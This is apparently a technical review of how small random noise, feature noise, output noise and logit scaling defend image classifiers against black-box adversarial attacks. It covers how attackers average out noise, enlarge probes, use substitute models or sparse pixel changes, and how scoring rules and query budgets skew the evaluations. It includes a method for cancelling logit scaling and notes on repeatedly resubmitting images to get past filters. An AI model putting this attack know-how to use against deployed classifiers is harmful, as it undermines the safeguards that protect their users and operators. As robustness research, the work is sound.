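### Noise in the hidden layers or the output

Nguyen and colleagues' formula for the chance of a wrong decision helps to explain why feature noise is harder to average away but doesn't resist averaging altogether. It covers single readings, but averaging $M$ readings simply divides the noise variance by $M$. The chance is then

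$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( \frac{\sqrt{2} \, \sigma r}{\mu \sqrt{M}} \right)$$

where $r$ is the length of the loss gradient at the noisy layer divided by its length at the input. For input noise, $r = 1$.

A layer with a larger $r$ makes the same amount of noise more disruptive, but the attacker can cancel this by using $r^2$ times as many repeats. If the ratio $\sigma r / \mu$ is 1, ten repeats reduce the share of wrong decisions from 30% to 13%. If the ratio is 3, ten repeats reduce the share only from 43% to 30%, and the attacker needs 90 repeats to reach 13%.

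The ratio $r$ can also change during an attack. When Nguyen and colleagues moved images one gradient step towards misclassification, $r$ tended to increase, so feature noise may become harder to average away as the attack proceeds.

On VGG19, Square attack needed roughly ten times as many repeats against feature noise as against input noise to reach a similar robust accuracy. It left 23.1% with feature noise after ten repeats, and 27.1% with input noise without averaging. Feature noise had a smaller advantage on ResNet50, where ten repeats left 21.1% with feature noise and 13.3% with input noise. Under SignHunter the figures were 11.3% and 9.4%, a difference of only 19 images out of 1,000.

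Feature noise also did worse than input noise in a test where the attacker saw only labels. Nguyen and colleagues ran the Sign Flip attack on VGG19 without averaging, and robust accuracy was 86.0% with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise, at almost the same clean accuracy. A defender who moves the noise into the hidden layers to resist Square attack may therefore lose some protection against label-only attacks.

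The best layer for adding noise isn't obvious either. Nguyen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to one layer at a time and ran Square attack with 1,000 queries. On VGG19, robust accuracy was highest with noise at layer 12 (63.0%) and lowest at layer 15 (50.6%). On a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, it was highest at layer 1 (77.3%) and lowest at layer 11 (48.3%). They don't report clean accuracy for each layer, so noise at some layers may have given higher robust accuracy only because it reduced clean accuracy more.

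The defender also has to tune feature noise for each network. Dashtbani and colleagues searched for the best standard deviation on four networks and chose values from 0.35 to 3.0. On VGG-16, their chosen setting lowered clean accuracy by three points, compared with half a point for input noise at σ = 0.02. Without averaging, Square attack succeeded on 54.4% of images against feature noise and 55.1% against input noise.

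Output noise gave even less consistent protection. On ResNet-18, it reduced Square attack's success rate to 66.2% without averaging, lower than with input noise, but on VGG-16 the attack still succeeded on 95.5% of images. Output noise is also the simplest kind to average away. If the defender adds zero-mean noise directly to the scores it returns, the average of many answers converges to the undefended network's scores, so Byun and colleagues' point about nonlinear networks doesn't apply.

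### Random scaling of the scores

Logit scaling was harder to average away than any of the noise defences. Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities. The defence multiplies all the logits by the same random number $m$, which it draws again for every query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. If two classes have original probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the reported probabilities satisfy

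$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left( \frac{p_i}{p_j} \right)^m$$

If the classifier gives an image of a cat 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", "cat" is twice as probable as "dog", but the reported ratio is 8 with $m = 3$ and 1.4 with $m = 0.5$. The margin therefore changes greatly from query to query, while the order of the classes stays the same. Because the order is unchanged, the model keeps its accuracy, but the defence does nothing against decision-based attacks, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge.

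With a range of 0.5 to 10, Square attack succeeded on 55.5% of images with ten repeats and 74.1% with 100. Dashtbani and colleagues expected a wider range to force the attacker to use more repeats. The results matched this expectation for up to ten repeats, at which point a range of 0.5 to 1,000 reduced the success rate to 42.5%. But with 25 repeats, the attack succeeded more often against the wider range (75.7%) than the narrower one (62.5%). They don't explain this reversal.

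An attacker who knows about the defence may not need to average at all. Taking logarithms of the equation gives

$$\log \frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = m \log \frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

so $m$ multiplies every log ratio equally, and dividing one log ratio by another removes it. In the example, the log ratio of "cat" to "dog" divided by that of "cat" to "fox" is 0.39 for every value of $m$. It falls to zero when "cat" and "dog" are equally probable, so the attacker can use it in place of the margin, with one query per input.

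When $m$ is very large, the smaller probabilities may round to zero, so the ratio can't be recovered from them. But in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker can avoid this problem by dividing one difference between logits by another, which cancels $m$. They tested averaging but not this attack, so their success rates may greatly understate what an informed attacker could do.

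Javeri and colleagues also ran Square attack with ten repeats against logit scaling on an ImageNet vision transformer, and it succeeded on 36.2% of images. They limited their attacks to 1,000 queries, which would leave only 100 different inputs for each image.

Results for two other defences suggest that the query limit also held back averaging against logit scaling. Both defences change the scores by a fixed rule, so repeating a query returns the same scores and uses up the query budget without adding information. Ten repeats reduced Square attack's success rate from 33.8% to 24.0% against one defence and from 26.7% to 21.9% against the other. The 36.2% success rate against logit scaling is therefore probably well below what averaging could achieve with more queries.

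### Adversarially trained models

Input noise protected models better against averaging when the models had also had adversarial training. In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) gave Square attack 10,000 steps with either ten or 50 repeats, allowing up to 100,000 or 500,000 queries per image. They set the l-infinity limit at 0.05 and appear to have used noise at σ = 0.05 throughout.

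They also tested two random transformations as alternatives to noise. One rotates the image by up to ten degrees in either direction, and the other crops it and resizes it to its original dimensions. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Repeats (M) | Adversarial training alone | With noise | With rotation | With cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 54.4% | 53.5% |
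| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 25.6% | 27.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 10 | 8.6% | 14.8% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50 | 36.1% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 50 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 63.2% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, noise added about 21 points when the attack used ten repeats and about 10 points when it used 50. Ali and colleagues conclude that input noise is significantly vulnerable to more repeats, whereas Qin and colleagues suggested that going beyond ten has a limited effect. But the ten-repeat and 50-repeat results came from different networks, so the smaller gain may be due to the network instead of the extra repeats.

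The table also overstates what the one-line defence would achieve, because Ali and colleagues combined the model's predictions over ten or 50 random runs to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A defender who answered real users this way would need ten or 50 times as much computation.

When attackers judged success from a single run, as in the small-noise defence, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with noise had a robust accuracy of 37.4%. Adversarial training alone gave 36.1%, so with noise the model classified only 13 more images per 1,000 correctly under attack. Single runs also give the attacker more chances to succeed through a random misclassification, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop from 46.1% to 37.4% came from better adversarial examples.

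More of the gain remained on ImageNet. In a test on 200 images with ten repeats, robust accuracy under single runs was 17.0% with noise and 10.5% without. It was 18.5% when Ali and colleagues combined the runs.

On the same 200 images, the model with feature noise classified 24.5% correctly under attack, compared with 18.5% for the model with input noise, a difference of 12 images. The model with feature noise also classified 12 more images correctly before the attack, so some of the difference may come from its higher clean accuracy.

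Rotation and cropping did at least as well as noise in every row of the table, but single runs overstated the robustness of cropping the most. On ResNet-18, its robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 26.4% with 50 repeats, well below that of adversarial training alone. When every image was rotated by a fixed angle, robust accuracy was 31.7% at five degrees and 26.6% at ten. The gain from rotation therefore depends on the angle being unpredictable, so attackers can average over it as they do with noise. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that more than 500 repeats might weaken all these random defences further.

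### Comparisons that leave out averaging

Some recent papers compare new defences with input noise but never average over that noise, so their results don't show how well input noise works against an attacker who plans for it. Javeri and colleagues included input noise at σ = 0.01 in their main comparison but not in their averaging test. Even without averaging, Square attack succeeded on 83.5% of images against a noisy ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 1,000 queries.

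Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, proposed a defence that changes the reported margin by a fixed rule with many jumps, so that a lower reported margin doesn't reliably mean a lower true one. They tested it alongside input noise on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the Square attack with 2,500 queries.

They also tried three adaptive versions of the attack. One accepts a worse result half the time, another does so less often as the attack proceeds, and the third reverses direction when it stops making progress. On a WideResNet-50 with noise at σ = 0.02, accuracy was 53.3% under the ordinary attack and between 53.1% and 56.2% under the adaptive versions. All three were designed mainly for defences that distort the scores predictably, and they are a poor test of random noise because none of them reduces it.

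Fu and colleagues consider repeated queries when they discuss their own defence. They reject a random version that chooses between two possible values for each reported margin, because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. The attacker could then follow the larger value, which always rises and falls with the true margin. They calculate that seeing both values would take five queries on average if the two were equally likely. The correct figure is three, which makes their objection slightly stronger.

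The largest open question is whether averaging would remove as much of the protection on transformers as it did on VGG19. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tried averaging on the transformers they tested. Without averaging, Fu and colleagues found that noise at σ = 0.02 left the transformer-based MaxViT-T with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 15.1% without a defence. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger effect on DeiT, another ImageNet transformer. Square attack with 10,000 queries reduced its accuracy to zero without a defence, but to only about 67% with input noise.

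## Attackers who do not need to average

An attacker can average out the defender's noise by repeating queries. Alternatively, the attacker can make trial changes large enough for their effects to stand out from the noise, or get attack directions from a substitute model that adds no noise. Larger changes require no extra queries, and an attacker with a good substitute model may need only one query to the defended model.

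### Larger probes

Qin and colleagues ran NES against a CIFAR-10 network with probe sizes from 0.0001 to 0.05. When the probe size and the noise level were both 0.01, the attack succeeded on almost every image. They conclude that earlier work, including the study by Byun and colleagues, overestimated how well small noise protects a network because it didn't consider larger probes.

The criticism is mostly fair. Byun and colleagues mention larger probes but object that these can make the gradient estimate worse, and they test only averaging. They ran HopSkipJump close to its default settings, with probes far smaller than the noise. They didn't run NES, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

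Newer results for NES agree with Qin and colleagues. Dashtbani and colleagues ran NES without averaging on three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. At σ = 0.01 it succeeded on 96% to 100% of images, compared with 99% to 100% without a defence, and successful attacks took 40% to 52% more queries. At σ = 0.02 success rates fell to 78% to 89%. They don't list the probe size among the attack settings, but a probe much smaller than the noise would be unlikely to do this well.

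Byun and colleagues' objection does hold for very large probes. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues found that raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%. They don't give the noise level for these figures, so how much of the increase depends on the defender's noise is unclear.

A Gaussian probe with μ = 0.05 has about the same l2 length as the largest perturbation that an l-infinity limit of 0.05 allows. The attacker therefore compares the current image with points about as far away as a finished adversarial example can be from the original, and learns little about the slope at the current image. Square attack has a similar problem, and its average number of queries doubled when Qin and colleagues raised its square size from 0.3 to 0.5.

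They conclude that attackers can't keep enlarging their probes, but attackers only need a probe about as large as the noise. Without fine-tuning, the defender can't raise σ much above 0.02 before accuracy suffers. At that noise level, in Qin and colleagues' main comparison, where they tuned both the probe size and the number of repeats, NES failed on only 5.0% of CIFAR-10 images but 24.5% of ImageNet images. Fine-tuning helps the defender because it allows σ = 0.05, and a probe that large is already inaccurate.

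Nguyen and colleagues varied the probe size for three attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy at the lower of their two noise levels. The query budget appears to be 1,000, because several figures match their 1,000-query results.

| Attack | μ | VGG19, input noise | VGG19, feature noise | ViT, input noise | ViT, feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.05 | 30.6% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 63.9% |
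| Square | 0.1 | 47.4% | 65.8% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Square | 0.2 | 32.1% | 59.7% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| Square | 0.3 | 27.0% | 54.9% | 47.1% | 51.9% |
| NES | 0.001 | 93.4% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| NES | 0.01 | 89.5% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| NES | 0.1 | 88.0% | 90.0% | 87.9% | 91.4% |
| NES | 0.2 | 93.6% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| SignHunter | 0.01 | 91.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| SignHunter | 0.05 | 22.7% | 43.2% | 34.8% | 42.5% |
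| SignHunter | 0.075 | 5.6% | 19.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% |
| SignHunter | 0.1 | 1.2% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 11.3% |

For Square attack, raising the square size from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered robust accuracy by about 20 points on both networks with input noise. One of them, ViT, is a vision transformer, so at least some of the high robustness reported for noisy transformers depends on the attack's settings. The NES results are less informative because the attack fooled few images at any probe size. It still did best at μ = 0.1 and worse at 0.2, as expected if a probe can be too large.

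SignHunter seems to gain the most from a larger probe, but its probe always equals the perturbation limit, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Raising μ from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore also lets the attacker change the image ten times as much, which would make an undefended network easier to fool too. Nguyen and colleagues give no undefended results for these limits, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 91.6% to 1.2% came from overcoming the noise.

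### Perturbations made on another model

A transfer attack doesn't measure the defended model at all. Suppose the finished perturbation δ has l2 length ε, $g$ is the gradient of the defended model's margin, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between δ and the direction in which that margin falls fastest. If the margin is roughly linear, then with noise η the model returns

$$L(x + \delta + \eta) \approx L(x) - c \, \epsilon \, \|g\| + \sigma \, \|g\| \, z$$

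where $z$ is a standard Gaussian value. The perturbation therefore outweighs the typical effect of the noise by a factor of $c\epsilon/\sigma$. Take a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 1, σ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 4, the rough figure implied by Byun and colleagues' measurements. Even a poor substitute with $c$ = 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.4, while the noise moves it by about 0.04. A query attacker using a probe of 0.001 has to detect a change of about 0.004 under the same noise.

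Whether a transfer attack succeeds depends on how well the substitute's gradients match the target's, and small noise barely affects that match. Byun and colleagues say they don't expect their defence to stop transfer attacks. They consider these attacks less of a threat because differences in training and architecture often make them fail.

The small-noise defence creates no such differences, because it adds noise only at prediction time and keeps the original network. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way, so an attacker can use any ordinarily trained public model as a substitute. It also paired 12 ImageNet networks from four families as substitutes and targets. All were vulnerable to examples made on other members of their own family, while success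 between families varied widely.

Qin and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their study, arguing that substitute models usually need the target's own training set, which real attackers can rarely get. Nguyen and colleagues left transfer attacks to future work.

Two papers suggest that output noise does not reliably stop transfer attacks. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes adding a tiny amount of noise to a model's outputs, but notes that this stops only query attacks. *Output Randomization* (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with heavy output noise against an attacker who knew its architecture and training data. The attack was very successful when the attacker trained the substitute model without noise, and much less successful when the attacker copied the defender's noisy training.

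A transfer attack also avoids most of the obstacles that make noise useful against query attacks. An attacker who sends one image is unaffected by a cap of 10,000 queries and gives the defender no series of similar images to detect.

### Combining a substitute with queries

Transfer attacks often fail on the first attempt, so some attackers use the substitute model's gradients to choose which directions to query. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks of this kind were the most efficient in both queries and perturbation size. Noise should hinder them less because the attacker starts with directions that are likely to help.

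Byun and colleagues tested one such hybrid, the Subspace attack, on 250 ImageNet images with an l-infinity limit. It used gradients from two smaller networks trained on a small separate dataset, so it didn't need the target's training set. This weakens Qin and colleagues' reason for leaving out substitute models. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 20,000 queries, without images misclassified from the start |
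|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 64.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 61.2% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 73.2% | 74.0% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial training | 71.6% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial training and noise, σ = 0.01 | 40.8% | 42.4% | 16.4% |

Noise at σ = 0.01 still protected about 39% of the images, but the attack's success rate was about six times the mean for the other attacks Byun and colleagues ran on ImageNet, which used l2 limits. The success rate did not rise between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, whereas against adversarial training alone it kept rising with extra queries. The substitutes' gradients were probably enough to fool the model on some images, and on the rest the noise probably stopped the attack from improving on those gradients.

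Adding adversarial training to the noise lowered the attack's success rate to 42.4%, and more than half of those successes were images the combined model misclassified before the attack began. Among images it initially classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 22%, compared with 61% for noise alone and 75% for adversarial training alone. If the two defences had worked independently, the rate would have been about 45%. They seem to reinforce each other because adversarial training makes the substitutes' gradients less useful, and noise makes it harder to find better directions by querying. The adversarial training used l2 perturbations, so a model trained against l-infinity perturbations might have done better.

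*RobustBlack* (2024) supports this account of adversarial training, although it didn't test noise. It tested substitute-model attacks on ImageNet models built to resist adversarial examples. Even with a robust model as the substitute, the best attack, BASES, succeeded on only 12.5% of images against the strongest target. Robust substitutes also made attacks on ordinary models less effective, so an ordinary substitute should work better against a model defended only by noise.

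*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) gives some evidence that substitutes help against other random defences. Its query attack combines a substitute's gradient with random directions. The attack was tried on three defences, one of which used randomization. In many cases its success rate was 20% to 40% higher than those of query attacks without a substitute, and it needed fewer queries.

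There appear to be no transfer or hybrid tests of Gaussian input noise from 2025 or 2026. Dashtbani et al. and Javeri et al. used only attacks that work without a substitute model. The best direct evidence is still a 2021 test by Byun et al., which used one attack and 250 images.

### Changing a few pixels a lot

Sparse attacks limit the number of pixels the attacker may change, but not how much each one changes. BruSLeAttack, a score-based example, replaces selected pixels with those of a fixed synthetic image and uses the results of earlier queries to decide which to replace next. Dashtbani and colleagues ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images, with these success rates:

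| Defence | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, 30 pixels | ImageNet, 100 pixels | ImageNet, 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 98.4% | 100% | 79.9% | 97.5% |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 96.9% | 99.9% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Feature noise | 87.1% | 97.5% | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| Output noise | 89.0% | 98.3% | 82.8% | 93.0% |

On CIFAR-10, noise at σ = 0.01 had almost no effect. Successful attacks on 10 pixels took 108 queries on average, compared with 98 without a defence. Javeri and colleagues found much the same with a budget of 1,000 queries, where the attack succeeded on 82.9% of images with noise and 79.8% without it.

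The noise worked better on ImageNet, probably because each pixel is a smaller part of the image. If the loss is linear and every pixel matters equally, shifting all three colours of one pixel by 0.5 changes the loss on a CIFAR-10 image about as much as noise at σ = 0.01 changes the difference between two readings. On a 224 by 224 image, the same shift has about a sixth of the effect of the noise. An attacker can compensate by changing more pixels at once, which fits the higher success rate with 300 pixels.

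A person may easily see ten altered pixels in a 32 by 32 image, so sparse attacks are a greater concern for systems that classify images without anyone looking at them.

### Larger and smaller limits

Most of the protection also disappears when the attacker may change every pixel by more. Dashtbani and colleagues repeated three attacks with the l-infinity limit raised from 0.05 to 0.1. These are the success rates against noise at σ = 0.02, without averaging:

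| Network and dataset | Square, 0.05 | Square, 0.1 | SignHunter, 0.05 | SignHunter, 0.1 | Bandit, 0.05 | Bandit, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 89.4% | 54.9% | 90.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 55.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 98.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.5% | 97.3% | 52.2% | 83.7% | 53.3% | 85.3% |

Square Attack succeeded on more than 97% of images on every network, averaging fewer than 100 queries when it succeeded. Doubling the perturbation limit also doubles the size of its trial changes relative to the noise.

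That ratio is only part of the explanation. Noise at σ = 0.01 with a limit of 0.05 has the same ratio as noise at σ = 0.02 with a limit of 0.1, yet Square attack succeeded on only 69% to 90% of images in the first case. A larger limit also puts more adversarial examples within reach, so the attacker can make more wrong decisions and still find one. A defender who doubled σ to match a doubled limit would lose accuracy without restoring the original protection.

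Tighter limits generally favour the defender. With l2 limits of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, noise at σ = 0.01 cut Square attack's success rate from at least 96% to about 30% on all three networks. But ZO-signSGD succeeded on 96.7% of ImageNet images without the noise and 96.2% with it. Byun and colleagues had tested other attacks at the same noise level and l2 limit, on the same type of network, and reported a mean success rate of 10.0%.

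The ZO-signSGD result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on only 79.2% of ImageNet images under the l-infinity limit of 0.05, which allows perturbations almost four times as long as the l2 limit does. An attack normally does better with a looser limit, so its settings may have differed between the two tests.

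## What counts as a successful attack on a random model

A classifier without noise gives an image the same label every time, so one wrong answer proves that an attack worked. Under the small-noise defence, the label can change between queries. The evaluator therefore has to decide how often the model must be wrong before an attack counts as a success, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two defences.

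### Three scoring rules

The first-error rule, which favours the attacker most, counts an attack as successful as soon as the model gives one wrong answer. The majority rule counts it as successful only if the model misclassifies the image on most fresh noise draws. An evaluator can also run each attacked image many times and report the mean accuracy, instead of labelling each attack a success or a failure.

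Suppose a model misreads an image on 2% of draws. If someone sends that image 100 times, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Under the first-error rule, the unaltered image would usually count as a successful attack. Under the majority rule, it would count as robust, and the model's mean accuracy on it would be 98%.

The table applies the rules to three imaginary models, with 100 queries per image.

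| How the model errs | Robust accuracy, first-error rule | Robust accuracy, majority rule | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads every image on 2% of draws | 13% | 100% | 98% |
| Always misreads one image in ten, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Misreads every image on 40% of draws | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The majority rule gives the last model a perfect score although two in five of its answers are wrong.

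Real errors are spread unevenly across images. Byun and colleagues found that noise at σ = 0.01 changed the label of clean CIFAR-10 images on 2.1% of draws, averaged over images. If every image had that error rate, 88% of them would produce an error within 100 queries. If all the errors came from images that the model misclassified half the time, only about 4% would. The true figure is between these two, probably nearer the low end, because noise mostly affects images close to the decision boundary.

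Nguyen and colleagues say that an attack succeeds if it fools the model in the majority of runs, but their formal definition uses the average output. The two criteria can give different results. Suppose the true class scores 0.55 on 60% of draws and 0.10 on the rest, and a single wrong class gets the remainder. The model is right on most draws, but the true class averages only 0.37, so the attack succeeds under the formal definition. With small noise, the scores vary roughly symmetrically around their average, so such cases should be rare.

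### Which attacker each rule describes

The first-error rule suits an attacker who needs one success and can keep trying, such as someone uploading a banned picture until the filter lets it through. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this advantage the "Nag Factor". The paper's attacker resubmits the same input and needs to see only the label. If the model classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each draw, it classifies all $N$ attempts correctly with probability $p^N$. At $p$ = 0.98, that probability is 82% for ten attempts and 13% for 100.

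A model that always uses the same noise doesn't have this weakness. It may always be wrong about some images, but an attacker gains nothing by trying again. Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and fresh noise using randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. Even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies, the model with fresh noise became less accurate than the one with fixed noise as the number of attempts grew.

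The small-noise defence cannot avoid this problem by fixing its noise without giving query attackers the consistent answers it is meant to deny them. The defender could derive the noise from the image, so that identical queries get identical answers, but an attacker could change one pixel by one level to get a new draw of noise.

The majority rule is closer to what an attacker needs when the model will classify the same image repeatedly, such as when a platform rescans its stored files, but it is still a weak test. If the model misreads an image on 60% of draws, the image passes ten checks in a row only 0.6% of the time. If the model misreads it on 99% of draws, it passes all ten 90% of the time. Athalye and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

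Mean accuracy applies when an attacker gets only one submission, as in a transfer attack. The attacker's chance of success is then the model's error rate on the finished image.

Byun and colleagues found that at σ = 0.01, the margin on CIFAR-10 images varied with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, the model misclassifies an image on 1% of noise draws when its average margin is about 0.09 above zero, and on 99% of draws when it is about 0.09 below zero. An attacker who needs only one error can stop searching at the first threshold and resubmit the image, with a 95% chance of success within 300 tries. Published query attacks usually keep searching instead of resubmitting their best image, so they may understate the threat from this kind of attacker.

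### The rules in published tests

Most of the main studies of small noise seem to use something close to the first-error rule. Byun and colleagues count an attack as successful if it finds an adversarial version of the image within the distance and query limits. Qin and colleagues say that attackers consider an attack successful once the margin loss is below zero. Neither group describes a further check on fresh noise.

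The attack programs are a likely reason. Byun and colleagues used a general robustness library for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and the inventors' code for the other attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues used the BlackboxBench implementations for most of theirs. These attacks were designed for models that always give the same answer to the same input, so a second check would be pointless.

Averaging can unintentionally change what counts as a success. Byun and colleagues' averaged version of HopSkipJump takes the most common label in $M$ queries as the model's answer. The ordinary attack needs only a single wrong label, whereas the version with 20 repeats needs the most common label to be wrong. Its successes should therefore be more reliable, so comparing the raw success rates probably understates the benefit of averaging.

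The first-error rule also favours defences whose randomness can't change the predicted label. Dashtbani and colleagues' logit scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so an attack on it can't succeed through a lucky draw. Input noise can change the label, so part of logit scaling's advantage in their tests may come from attacks that beat input noise through lucky draws. Those successes are real for an attacker who needs only one, but they are weak evidence of how many images reliably fool the model.

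Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, studied defences that use a generative model to clean each image through a series of random steps. One of these defences had a published robust accuracy of 46.88% under an attack called DiffAttack. When Du and colleagues ran the attack themselves and tested the resulting images on fresh randomness, robust accuracy was 55.49% with one draw per image and 61.57% when they combined 50 draws. They warn that recording a success the first time the defence fails under any random state can overstate an attack. However, they also fixed problems in existing code, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

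Combining draws can lower robust accuracy. Against Du and colleagues' own stronger attack, the same defence's robust accuracy fell from 45.69% with one draw to 42.75% with 50. Combining draws selects the answer the model usually gives for each image. After a weak attack, many images are misclassified only occasionally, so combining draws corrects them. A strong attack leaves more of the uncertain images misclassified on most draws, and combining draws makes those wrong.

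### Counting queries

When an attack averages over repeated queries, its success can also depend on how the evaluator sets the query budget. The evaluator can fix the total number of queries, multiply that total by the number of repeats, or limit the number of iterations. In Qin and colleagues' tests of NES on ImageNet, averaging over ten repeats made the attack weaker when the total was fixed and stronger when the total was multiplied by ten.

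A fixed total query budget shows what an attacker can do under a cap that the service enforces. A multiplied budget shows whether the noise averages out when queries are plentiful, but it needs the ordinary attack with the same larger total as a control, to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of extra queries. An iteration limit also mixes up these effects, but less visibly, as it did in Dashtbani and colleagues' averaging test.

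Even when an evaluator fixes the total number of queries, the limit chosen can affect whether averaging appears to help the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran Square attack against VGG19 with input noise on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 queries, robust accuracy appears to have been about 31% without averaging, and it was 30.2% with ten repeats. With 10,000 queries, ten repeats lowered it from 27.1% to 3.2%.

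The average number of queries is also easy to misread, because most papers calculate it only over successful attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues report that Square attack took an average of 74 queries on an undefended ImageNet model and 14 on the same model with the widest logit scaling. The average fell because the defence stopped the attack on about half of the images, and the attacks that still succeeded needed few queries.

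Counting the queries used in failed attempts gives a better estimate of how many queries an attacker needs per success. With input noise at σ = 0.02, the attack succeeded on 75.45% of images after an average of 179 queries. If every failed attempt used all 10,000 queries, the attacker needed about 3,400 queries per success, compared with about 10,600 for logit scaling. An attacker who gives up early on difficult images would need far fewer in both cases.

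### Matching defences on lost accuracy

Almost any random defence can gain robustness by adding more noise, so a comparison is fair only if both defences reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs by about the same amount. Using the same σ doesn't ensure this. In Dashtbani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, input noise at σ = 0.02 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point for VGG-16, 3.4 points for ResNet-18 and 4.0 points for a WideResNet. Noise in a hidden layer is on a different scale, so its σ isn't comparable with that of input noise at all.

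Nguyen and colleagues instead chose noise levels that caused a similar loss of accuracy, but the match was sometimes loose. These are their results for VGG19 on ImageNet under Square attack with 10,000 queries:

| Intended accuracy loss | Defence | Actual loss (percentage points) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Input noise | 0.97 | 6.9% |
| About 1% | Feature noise | 1.55 | 21.6% |
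| About 2% | Input noise | 2.78 | 17.8% |
| About 2% | Feature noise | 3.00 | 22.2% |

At the lower level, feature noise appears to be almost 15 points better, but it also reduced accuracy more. Linear interpolation between the two input-noise results suggests that input noise would have reached about 10% at the same accuracy loss. The difference in accuracy loss therefore explains three or four points of the gap, and most of the advantage at that level is real. At the higher level, where the accuracy losses were closer, the advantage was only 4.4 points.

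### Which images count

Errors that the model made before the attack can also change the ranking. In Byun and colleagues' test of the Subspace attack on 250 ImageNet images, the adversarially trained model misread 65 of them from the start, and the model with noise misread four. The results support three different measures:

| Measure | Noise, σ = 0.01 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, out of 250 images | 61.2% | 81.6% |
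| New errors, out of 250 images | 59.6% | 55.6% |
| New errors, out of images correct before the attack | 60.6% | 75.1% |

Adversarial training looks better only in the middle row, which in effect counts as protected the 65 images that the adversarially trained model misclassified before the attack. The bottom row measures how well each defence resists the attack. The top row is more useful to a user who cares about correct answers. Subtracting its values from 100% gives the robust accuracy on this sample, which is 38.8% for noise and 18.4% for adversarial training. However, the sample favours noise because Byun and colleagues selected it using the model to which they then added the noise.

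Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly for an attack to count, and that some papers count any change of label as a success. That definition doesn't work for a noisy model, because the noise alone can change the original image's label.

### Retuning the attack for each defence

Qin and colleagues' NES results show that an attack's settings can determine how strong a noise defence appears, and the best settings can differ even between two random defences. With 1,000 queries, Nguyen and colleagues' Square attack on VGG19 did best against input noise with five repeats, which left robust accuracy at 24.2%, compared with 30.2% for ten. Against feature noise it did best with ten repeats, which left robust accuracy at 46.7%, compared with 53.0% for five. An evaluator who used five repeats for both defences would put the advantage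 of feature noise at 29 points, and one who used ten would put it at 17. The advantage is 22.5 points when each defence is tested with the setting that damages it most.

Dashtbani and colleagues tuned feature noise for each network but kept input noise at two fixed levels and used one set of attack settings per dataset.

### Guidance for random defences

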